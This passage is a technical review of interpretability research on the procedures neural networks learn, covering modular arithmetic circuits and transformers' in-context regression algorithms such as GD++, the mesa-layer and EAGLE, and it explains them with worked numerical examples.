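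Later theory supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs, each neuron almost always settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The neuron's weights also take the form u·ρ(x)v, with just two vectors, as in the account by Wu and colleagues. The theorem doesn't require those vectors to come from a small set of corners, so it doesn't settle what role cosets play.

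### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the conflicting accounts describe one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits arithmetic with a composite number into smaller problems. To add 9 and 14 modulo 15, for example, a person can add them modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 5, which gives 3. The numbers below 15 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5 are 3, 8 and 13. These two lists are cosets, and the answer is 8, the only number in both.

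A neuron that responds to its input as a wave can pick out a coset. With n = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, which form a coset. With n = 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency almost repeats every six numbers, so 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12 all lie near its peak. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. These numbers are neighbours on the Clock's circle for that frequency.

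Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and a few frequencies together single it out. By the paper's theorem on random frequencies, six are enough when n = 113 to give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.6, out of a maximum score of 6, with at least 90 per cent probability. The number of frequencies needed grows logarithmically with n, or O(log n), as it does for exact remainders.

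They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They fitted waves to the neurons, then replaced the neurons with the fitted formulas. Accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with n, for both prime and composite n. When n was 66, every type of network favoured frequencies that gave exact cosets. However, networks with one layer of neurons and no learned embedding used nearly every possible frequency, and the researchers don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number so much.

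Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found another variant in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Such a network arranges the input pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Pizza's disc is a flattened projection of that torus, so the researchers treat the two variants as members of one family.

Whether this settles the matter depends on how much detail an algorithm may leave out. McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links and is the same algorithm whatever format a program stores its list in. On that view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. The scheme explains well why so few frequencies suffice, but it cannot explain why networks with and without ordinary attention differ in gradient symmetricity. Its link to permutation groups is a conjecture that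 relies on the disputed coset account.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

These disputes might end if better tests ruled out all accounts but one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria make a network's explanation identifiable in the same sense.

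Researchers trained a tiny network, with two layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several chains of simpler operations can compute it. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the search found 85 sub-networks that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a chain of logical operations. The researchers also tried the reverse, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for ways to match them to the activations. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted, with 159 matches in total that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

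Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of sub-network interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. That suggests the ambiguity arises partly because the task is so simple. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, compared with the 14,400 questions for five objects. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently but think this needs to be demonstrated.

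How researchers match algorithms to activations can also create ambiguity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if the translation between them can be complicated enough. They demonstrated this with randomly weighted language models that couldn't do a simple sentence-completion task. In a typical sentence, John and Mary go shopping together and John hands someone a drink, and the model has to supply the missing name, "Mary". A sufficiently flexible translation still achieved 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, because the translation itself performed the computation. Allowing only simple linear translations avoids this problem, but then the test misses anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

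One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. That is enough for someone who only wants a method that works as code, but not enough to credit the network with discovering the method.

### When two interpretations count as the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that one network can have many interpretations and that many networks can share an interpretation. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers ask whether two networks work the same way without first specifying how they work.

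One method for comparing two networks creates variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether each variant's activations are closer to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 if the variants are no closer to their original network than to the other, and near 0 if they are consistently closer to their original.

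They tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity can also measure how similar two algorithms are. On the John and Mary task, it separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, in which earlier researchers had found different circuits. It averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

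This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. It defines what it means for two networks to share an algorithm, which could help with cases like the Clock and the Pizza. But it doesn't produce an algorithm that a person could learn, and to make the variants, researchers must already know which parts of a network are unimportant.

### The bias toward familiar algorithms

Researchers still have to propose the algorithms to test. Méloux and colleagues write that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates, and Sun and Toneva call the process highly ad hoc. Researchers can test only hypotheses they can state, so they tend to find procedures made from mathematics they already know. McCracken and colleagues first hypothesised that networks would learn the Chinese remainder theorem. When many of the learned frequencies didn't fit, they loosened the theorem until it covered those too. Their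 account may be right, but a team that started from different mathematics might have generalised differently.

Searching for concepts has the same limitation. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) looked inside group networks for three textbook concepts: commutativity, subgroups and the identity element. It found signs that networks trained on modular addition treat a + b and b + a as related. For some subgroups, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether both inputs were members, although the training data did not label subgroups. It found no sign that the networks treat the identity element as special. No network could reliably combine the identity with an element missing from its training questions, but training had not set the input weights for that element. Kvinge and colleagues could not tell whether the networks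 lacked the concept or the tests had missed it. The tests also would not have found a concept that no textbook contains.

The bias has exceptions. Stander and colleagues thought of cosets after plotting one neuron's inputs and noticing that they took only a few distinct values. Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza after finding networks that the Clock did not fit, so failed explanations can show where to look for something new. Wu and colleagues had about fifty networks that their algorithm didn't explain. They suggested that the ones with missing pairs of corners might be approximating a sum by an integral, an idea they took from Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition.

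## What procedures do transformers use to learn from examples in a prompt?

A network trained on modular addition or permutations performs the same task on every input, but a language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French, although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning and want to know what procedure turns the examples into an answer.

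Many researchers study how transformers learn from examples in a prompt by using numbers instead of words. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) established the standard experiment, in which a prompt contains pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of d numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them, y = w·x. The coefficients w are chosen at random for each prompt and never appear in it. After the pairs comes a new x, and the network has to predict its y. The network is trained on a great many prompts, each with its own w, so memorising coefficients doesn't help. With d = 20, a trained transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1.

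People have been solving this problem for two centuries, so researchers had several known algorithms to compare with the networks.

### Three standard methods

Least squares chooses the coefficients w that minimize the total squared error on the examples. If X is a table with one example per row and y is the column of answers, the solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The matrix XᵀX, written Σ here, measures how much the inputs vary in each direction. It also gives the curvature of the error, which is how sharply the error bends as w changes.

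Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually w = 0, and repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It is slow when the error curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because steps short enough to avoid overshooting in the sharply curved directions make little progress in the flatter ones. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, κ, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

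Newton's method is a second-order method, which means it uses the curvature as well as the slope. The version relevant here improves an estimate M of the inverse of Σ by repeatedly replacing M with 2M − MΣM. If Σ is the number 5, its inverse is 0.2, and a first guess of 0.1 leads to 0.15, 0.1875, 0.1992 and 0.199997. The number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of κ.

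### One attention layer as one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. They used a linear transformer, which leaves out softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Each position holds one example's x and y together, and the last position holds the new x with a zero in place of its y.

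The layer multiplies the new x by each example's x, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then uses these scores to weight the examples' answers. With N examples and a step size η, the result is

(η/N) · [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)] = (η/N) · [y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N] · x.

On the right, everything before the final x is the value of w after one gradient step from zero, if the error is half the average squared error. The layer therefore produces the same prediction as gradient descent without ever writing down w. (In the actual construction the prediction comes out with a minus sign, which the last step of the network reverses.)

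Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3 and η is 0.2. Gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer computes the scores 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, then uses them to make the same prediction, 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3.

The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. But the layer also applies the same operation to the examples, subtracting from each y the value predicted by w = 1, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second identical layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5, and a third brings it to 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining error, as another step of gradient descent would.

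The algebra shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights looked like the hand-made ones, and averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same error. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied the trained layer and gradient descent 50 times in a row, scaling every update by 0.75, their errors fell similarly.

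This evidence of faithfulness is unusually direct because it comes from comparing the weights themselves, but it applies to a very simplified network. An ordinary softmax layer with one head (one set of attention scores) could not match a gradient step. A layer with two heads came much closer, because subtracting one head's output from the other's removes part of the distortion that softmax introduces.

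### GD++

Deeper linear transformers did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the advantage to a second operation in each layer, which changes the inputs as well as the answers. They called the combined procedure GD++. In the notation of Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, the extra operation is

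x ← (I + ωΣ)x,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, ω is a number set by training, and each layer computes Σ afresh from its current inputs. The new x goes through the same transformation as the examples, so a linear rule still connects inputs to answers.

With a negative ω, this shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If the curvature is 6 in one direction and 1 in another, and ω = −0.1, the layer multiplies the inputs by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the first direction and by 0.9 in the second. Curvature depends on the square of the inputs, so it becomes 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 and 1 × 0.81 = 0.81. The condition number falls from 6 to about 1.2. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent could leave 71 per cent of the error after each step before this change, but leaves at most 8 per cent after it. Mathematicians call this preconditioning. In two-layer networks trained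 on prompts with 25 examples, the learned ω was about −0.099.

GD++ closely matched the predictions of the deeper networks, but the evidence from the weights was weaker. Averaging trained and hand-made weights worked for a network that used the same layer twice, but it raised the error for networks with five separate layers. The researchers left finding a better way to align the weights to later work.

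### What the theorems guarantee

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked which weights are best for this task. They proved that if the inputs follow a normal distribution, no single linear attention layer can have a lower average error than one that performs a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. "Preconditioned" here means that each direction has its own step size. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the best step size with n examples is

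1 / [(n + 1)λ/n + T/n],

where T is the total variance over all directions. If there are two directions, with variances 9 and 1, ten examples give step sizes of 0.09 and 0.48. With unlimited examples they would be 0.11 and 1. The steps are shorter when examples are few because a small sample gives an unreliable picture of the data.

The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not by itself show that training reaches them. Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang and others separately proved that it does for the single layer. The guarantee for deeper networks is much weaker. Ahn and colleagues restricted the weights to a special form and showed that some critical points of the training error correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. At a critical point, the error is level or almost level in every direction. With a looser restriction and inputs that vary equally in every direction,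 one critical point corresponds to GD++. A critical point need not be a minimum, and the researchers proved that other critical points exist.

They also trained three-layer networks, which ended up close to the predicted weights with almost no error. Those networks had the same restrictions on their weights as the theorems, so the experiment doesn't show what an unrestricted transformer would learn.

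### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a full 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer with softmax. It learned from prompts of up to 40 examples, each with an input of 20 numbers. To measure its progress after each layer, they froze the network and trained a separate readout to extract a prediction at that point. Then, for each standard method, they looked for the number of steps that gave errors most similar to that layer's.

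From layer 3 to layer 9, each extra layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with each layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In the last few layers, both the transformer and Newton's method had practically reached the least-squares solution.

A harder test used data with a condition number of 100. The steep and shallow directions differed in every prompt, so no fixed set of step sizes stored in the weights could have corrected for them. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on easy data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well, so a 12-layer network that performed one plain gradient step per layer could not have come close to that accuracy.

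These results count strongly against plain gradient descent, but they don't show that the transformer uses Newton's method specifically. The number of steps that BFGS, another second-order method, needs to match a layer also grows in proportion to the layer's depth, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this class. They proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. But that construction performs one iteration per layer, so it doesn't explain how trained layers achieve three. The comparison also relies on predictions read from the activations, and it didn't involve changing those activations to see how later layers use them.

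GD++ may explain the speed. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, it reaches an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), the same rate as iterative Newton. The two findings are therefore compatible, because layers that each take a gradient step while improving the conditioning can together progress about as fast as Newton's method.

### Learning from sequences

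All these experiments trained the network on regression problems, which directly rewarded learning from examples. Language models are instead trained to predict the next item in a sequence. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this by training transformers to predict the next observation in a sequence of numerical observations. In the simplest version, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix W, plus some noise, and every sequence had a different W. To predict well, the network had to estimate W from the sequence so far.

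A gradient step needs an input and its answer in the same position, but each position started with only one observation. In the trained networks, the first attention layer copied the previous observation next to the current one, so each position then held both an input and its answer. When the observations revealed only part of the system's state, the networks combined several earlier observations.

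Later layers appeared to reduce the prediction error by gradient steps and improve the conditioning at the same time. Probes, which are simple readouts trained to find a particular quantity in the activations, recovered both the next observation and the preconditioned inputs more accurately with each layer. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, but two other results also supported this account. When the researchers replaced a softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, the error hardly changed, provided that the observations had enough dimensions and the layer was not the first. A seven-layer transformer's error also fell with sequence length in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformer.

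The researchers explained the exact steps less completely. In six-layer linear transformers, they could reduce the 3,200 weights in each head to 16 numbers with almost no loss, but they found the resulting formula too convoluted to match exactly to their algorithm.

The copying step explained why language models sometimes get worse with the first few examples before they improve. The sequence-trained transformers did the same when given regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. Their first layer paired each item with the next, so it also treated x₂ as the answer to y₁. An ordinary least-squares program given the same false pairs showed the same early rise in error.

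### A layer that solves the problem at once

If attention layers gradually approach a least-squares solution, a network with a layer that computes it directly should need fewer layers. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer and called it the mesa-layer, after "mesa-optimization", an AI-safety term for an optimisation process that training creates inside a model. The mesa-layer works like linear attention, except that it multiplies the current input by an inverse matrix before comparing it with the earlier ones. The matrix corrects for how much the inputs so far vary in each direction, and the layer updates it with each new input. A network with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven attention layers on the synthetic sequences.

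The first version was impractical for language. It had to process training text one item at a time, which made it about ten times slower than its competitors at 400 million weights. It also could not be trained with a mechanism for gradually forgetting old text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 23 per cent worse. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) fixed both problems. The new version finds the solution with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver from the 1950s, and can process many positions in parallel.

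The researchers trained models with up to a billion weights on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, MesaNet predicted text as well as a transformer of the same size, and better than earlier recurrent models, which store information from the text in a fixed-size memory. It scored higher than the transformer on unscrambling words from examples (10.1 versus 7.0) but lower on recalling information from the prompt (41.8 versus 52.3).

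The solver normally runs 30 iterations for each prediction in each head. Stopping once the answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine without making predictions worse, but MesaNet still needs more computation than competing models. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) and *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) criticise this extra computation, and the second proposes a layer that needs no iterative solver. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) builds on the mesa-layer.

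The mesa-layer is the clearest practical result of the research on in-context regression, although people might have designed a layer like it without that research. DeltaNet, a 2021 design, built a gradient step into each update before anyone reported finding gradient steps in trained transformers. Garnelo and Czarnecki's "intention layer", from 2023, uses the same formula as the mesa-layer but without the restriction to earlier items in the sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge both.

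### Do language models work this way?

Results from small linear networks may reveal little about commercial language models, which contain softmax, many heads and large layers of neurons. Language also has no single hidden rule of the form y = w·x. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared learning from a prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Giving the model examples in its prompt changed its output probabilities differently from training it on those examples by gradient descent. This is evidence against a simple equivalence, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that adjusts some smaller internal model, as the regression studies describe. Shen and colleagues regard the question as open.

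More recent papers question whether transformers learn to use gradient descent even on simple tasks. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems, then changed the distribution of the answers while keeping the inputs similar. This should make little difference to gradient descent, whose speed depends on the inputs, but the transformer's accuracy dropped badly. The paper concludes that the transformer was probably not running a standard numerical algorithm. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) also describes the experimental evidence for learned gradient descent as unclear, and constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer for a simple case by a different method.

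*From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can fit both linear and non-linear functions from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so, but it did not establish what procedure they use. MesaNet is the best recent evidence that the least-squares theory is relevant to language, because a layer that solves regression problems improved predictions of real text. However, MesaNet's designers built the solver in, so its success suggests only that least squares is useful to a language model. Finding the same operation in models that were free to learn something else would be stronger evidence.

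Earlier work had also found the copying step in ordinary language models, as the first half of a circuit called an induction head. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. There seems to be no comparable evidence from a large pretrained model for the gradient steps or preconditioning.

### Mostly rediscoveries

The main methods behind these procedures were already known. Gauss wrote about least squares in the early nineteenth century, and gradient descent dates from the same century. Schulz published the iterative form of Newton's method in 1933. The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues proposed for deep sequence models approximates an inverse with a Neumann series. They identify this series with Richardson's method and speed it up with Chebyshev's, and numerical analysts have long known both.

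GD++ is a less clear case, better described as a new arrangement of known operations than as a rediscovery. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that its transformation resembles a Neumann series cut off after very few terms, and preconditioning was already routine. But Ahn and colleagues describe combining a gradient step with a transformation of the data as a novel method, and researchers did find it by studying trained networks. Stronger candidates for new algorithms came from harder problems. On these, linear transformers learned to rescale their answers according to the noise in the data, or to run the method called EAGLE.

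## Have transformers found numerical methods that people lacked?

In most of the regression experiments so far, the answers in a prompt followed a linear rule exactly, which leaves little room to improve on least squares. Vladymyrov and colleagues made the problem harder by adding random errors to the answers. The typical size of these errors, σ, was constant within a prompt but varied between prompts, and the transformer was not given its value.

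When the answers are noisy, least squares fits the errors as well as the rule. If σ is known, the best estimate in this set-up comes from ridge regression, w = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. With 20 examples that vary equally in every direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares answer by about 20/(20 + σ²), which is 0.95 when σ is 1 and 0.44 when σ is 5. Someone who doesn't know σ has to estimate it from the same few examples, and no obvious formula gives the best answer.

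### Adjusting to unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers with up to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples, each with ten input numbers. The largest trained weights lay mostly on the diagonals of their grids, so the researchers also trained networks that had only diagonal weights. These did nearly as well in most tests, and four numbers describe each of their layers completely. If a is the sum of the products yx over the examples, and q is the sum of the squared answers, a layer computes

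x ← x + ω₁Σx + ω₃ya

y ← y + ω₂(a·x) + ω₄qy.

GD++ uses only ω₁, which improves the conditioning, and ω₂, which takes a gradient step. The other two coefficients let the network respond to noise.

The simpler of these is ω₄, which rescales the answers and the prediction. Noisy answers have larger squares, so q is larger in noisy prompts, and a negative ω₄ shrinks the prediction more. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that two layers are enough if σ can take only two values and there are unlimited examples. Suppose the values are 1 and 3, and the inputs are scaled so that ridge regression multiplies the least-squares answer by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 when σ = 1 and 0.1 when σ = 3. The first layer can take a gradient step of size 0.55, and the second can multiply the result by 1 − σ²/11. This gives 0.55 × 10/11 = 0.5 when σ = 1 and 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.1 when σ = 3.

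The same two layers would fail at σ = 5, where they would multiply by −0.7 instead of 0.04. A wider range of noise therefore calls for more layers. When σ ranged from 0 to 5, the diagonal networks' error exceeded that of ridge regression with the true σ by 0.242 with two layers and by 0.059 with four.

The coefficient ω₃ changes the inputs, which affects the prediction only in later layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues found, using an approximation that ignores part of the change, that ω₃ multiplies the next gradient step by 1 + ω₃R, where R is the sum of the squared errors left after a least-squares fit. A negative ω₃ shortens the steps in noisy prompts. Statisticians get a similar benefit by stopping gradient descent early, before it starts to fit the noise.

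Over several layers, ω₃ also produces something like momentum. Gradient descent with momentum, also called the heavy-ball method, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so movement in a consistent direction builds up. In the diagonal networks, a vector u accumulates gradients from earlier layers and affects later updates of w. The resemblance is loose, because data-dependent matrices replace the method's two fixed settings.

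Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, studied a simplified transformer that writes out successive estimates of w. They first trained it to imitate gradient descent, then to get each estimate as close as possible to the true w. They proved that it ends up approximating the heavy-ball method. The proof needs strong assumptions, including a particular pattern of starting weights. The transformer discovered the method in the sense that no training example used it, but the method dates from 1964.

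Vladymyrov and colleagues compared their seven-layer networks with three forms of ridge regression. Each number below is the amount by which a method's error exceeds that of ridge regression with the true σ, so lower is better.

| Method | σ between 0 and 2 | σ between 0 and 5 | σ either 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD++ | 0.066 | 0.344 | 0.222 |
| Diagonal weights | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Unrestricted weights | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
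| Ridge, one noise estimate for all prompts | 0.066 | 0.365 | 0.222 |
| Ridge, noise estimated for each prompt | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| The same, tuned for each range of noise | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.021 |

GD++ does about as well as ridge regression with a single guess at the noise. The other networks beat ridge regression that uses an ordinary noise estimate for each prompt, and roughly match the tuned version, without inverting a matrix. When the per-prompt method used gradient descent instead of inversion, it needed about 100 iterations to reach the same answer.

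Vladymyrov and colleagues call the algorithm novel. Its combination of shrinkage, momentum and variable step sizes may well be, although each was already familiar. Its practical use is less clear. The four-number description is exact for the diagonal networks, but the researchers believe the unrestricted ones compute something different. A seven-layer diagonal network also has 28 coefficients trained for a particular range of noise, and nobody seems to have turned them into a general rule that works without retraining. The researchers say they don't know whether the algorithm is optimal or extends to larger datasets, more complicated functions and more realistic transformers.

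### Filling in a missing block

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted a numerical method called EAGLE from networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of tables. EAGLE has no list of trained coefficients. The researchers divided each table into four blocks, with A and C in the top row and B and D below them, and replaced D with zeros. The tables had low rank, which here means that the lower rows were combinations of the upper ones, so some matrix W satisfied both B = WA and D = WC.

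In the smallest case, the upper row is 1, 2, 3 and the lower row is 2, 4 and a missing number. The lower row is twice the upper one, so the missing number is 6. This is also a regression problem, where the columns of A are the inputs of the examples, B holds their answers, C is the new input and D is the answer to predict. With larger blocks, the task also includes the Nyström approximation, a standard way to estimate the unseen part of a large table of similarities.

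The training tables were 20 × 20, with a 2 × 2 corner missing, and their condition numbers were around 1,000. Lutz and colleagues trained linear transformers in three settings. In the unconstrained setting, attention could use all the data. In the distributed setting, the researchers split A and B among several imaginary machines and assigned each attention head to one of them, so the head could compare only the data on that machine. In the compute-limited setting, attention had to compress the 18 columns of A and B into five before comparing rows, which reduces the computation in each layer.

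### From weights to an update rule

The researchers simplified the trained weights in stages, checking at each stage that the predictions stayed about as good. They started with eight attention heads per layer and found that one was enough in the unconstrained setting. They then set small weights to zero and grouped the remaining ones into two or three distinct values. Next, they tested whether the resulting grids were sparse, low-rank or random. Finally, they looked for a pattern in how the values changed from layer to layer.

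In the unconstrained setting, almost everything off the diagonals disappeared, and three numbers described each layer. Those numbers followed the size of A. If ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A (the most that A can stretch any vector) and ρ = 1/‖A‖², each layer computes

A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

B ← B − ηρBAᵀA

C ← C − γρAAᵀC

D ← D + γρBAᵀC,

where η and γ are constants and the right-hand sides use the old values of all four blocks.

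The last two lines move the answer from C to D. The quantity D + WC stays the same at every step, because D gains whatever WC loses. D starts at zero, so this quantity starts as WC, the correct answer, and D must approach that answer as C shrinks to zero. In the small table, AAᵀ = 1 + 4 = 5 and BAᵀ = 2 + 8 = 10. With γ = 1, the first step changes C from 3 to 3 − 5 × 3/5 = 0 and D from 0 to 10 × 3/5 = 6.

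The distributed networks learned the same update on each machine. Although the design let machines exchange everything, they sent only their changes to C and D, which the algorithm averages. For a single missing number, each machine sends about 2d numbers per round, where d is the number of rows in A. The compute-limited networks also learned the same update, but applied it after compressing the columns with what looked like a random projection.

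To test whether the network follows the algorithm, Lutz and colleagues compared the algorithm's blocks with the network's activations after each of four layers. The average squared difference per entry stayed below 6 × 10⁻⁴ in all three settings. The weights also have the form the algorithm requires. The match isn't perfect, however, because replacing two separately fitted scales with a fixed ratio changed the predictions by a squared difference of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the network's own prediction error. In the compute-limited setting, two blocks of weights that should have been identical apart from sign and scale differed by 28 per cent.

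### Why the first two lines matter

One step solved the small table because A had only one nonzero singular value. Suppose instead that A has singular values of 1 and 0.1, so its condition number is 10. With γ = 1, the last two lines multiply the error in each direction by 1 − s², where s is the singular value for that direction. One step therefore removes all the error in the strong direction (s = 1) but only 1 per cent of it in the weak one (s = 0.1). If A never changed, reducing the error in the weak direction to below 1 per cent of its initial value would take more than 450 steps.

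The first two lines of the update fix this as GD++ does, by multiplying each singular value s by 1 − ηs²/‖A‖². With η = 1/3, the first step reduces the singular values from 1 and 0.1 to 0.667 and 0.0997. Rescaling A so that the larger value is 1 again makes the smaller one 0.1495, so the condition number is now 6.69. Repeating these steps lowers the condition number to 4.49, 3.05, 2.11, 1.52, 1.18, 1.04 and 1.002.

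At first, the condition number falls by about a third at each step. Once it is close to 1, each step roughly squares its excess over 1, so progress is fast at the end. The prediction improves along with it. In the weak direction, 64 per cent of the error remains after five steps, 0.7 per cent after eight, and about 0.002 per cent after nine.

Lutz and colleagues proved that with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of κ, plus a very small term for accuracy. The trained networks used different constants, η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. They also scaled their steps to the largest ‖A‖ in a typical training batch, because their fixed weights could not adjust to each table. For a table at that maximum, η = 1 would reduce the largest singular value to zero. Most tables have a smaller ‖A‖ and get a gentler step, and the researchers attribute occasional spikes in the training error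 to tables with an unusually large ‖A‖. The algorithm with the guarantee is therefore a corrected version of what the networks do, and it requires calculating ‖A‖ for each problem.

### Fewer steps, but more expensive ones

Lutz and colleagues report that EAGLE needs about 100 times fewer iterations than the conjugate gradient method when κ is 10⁴. But a conjugate gradient iteration multiplies a matrix by a few vectors, while an EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices together. For a 240 × 240 matrix, the size in most of their tests, an EAGLE iteration takes roughly 240 times as much arithmetic, so EAGLE needs more arithmetic overall. Modern hardware multiplies matrices very efficiently, so the difference in running time may be smaller than the difference in arithmetic.

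EAGLE compares less well with QR factorisation, which rewrites the matrix once in a form that makes the equations easy to solve. The computation this takes doesn't depend on κ and is of the same order as a single EAGLE iteration. The researchers say that EAGLE matches QR-based solvers up to a logarithmic factor, but EAGLE is the one that needs more computation by that factor. For a problem that fits on one machine, a standard QR solver is still hard to beat.

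Compressing 240 columns to 30 cut the time per iteration from 21 to 5 milliseconds, but it would make the method slower overall, because the number of iterations grows in proportion to the compression and would be about eight times as high. At κ = 10⁴, EAGLE still reached an error of 10⁻⁶ in about a third of the time that conjugate gradient took on randomly compressed data.

EAGLE's clearest gain was over gradient descent in the distributed setting, where sending messages often takes longer than computing. Both methods send the same amount of data per round, but EAGLE reached an error of 0.01 within 15 rounds with one, three, five or eight machines. Gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds.

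Those results depend on how the data are divided. Lutz and colleagues measure this with a diversity index, α. For any direction, they calculate how much of it each machine's data cover and average over the machines, and α is the lowest such average. Once each machine has conditioned its own data, the number of rounds grows with 1/α. The fast results came from data with α close to 1. (The paper describes this as the case in which the machines cover separate directions, but by its own formula two machines that each cover half of the directions have an α of 1/2.)

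Gradient descent is also a weak baseline. Lutz and colleagues left out conjugate gradient because they thought the machines would have to share all their data to run it. But the method needs only the product of AAᵀ with a vector, and each machine can compute its own part of that product and send the result.

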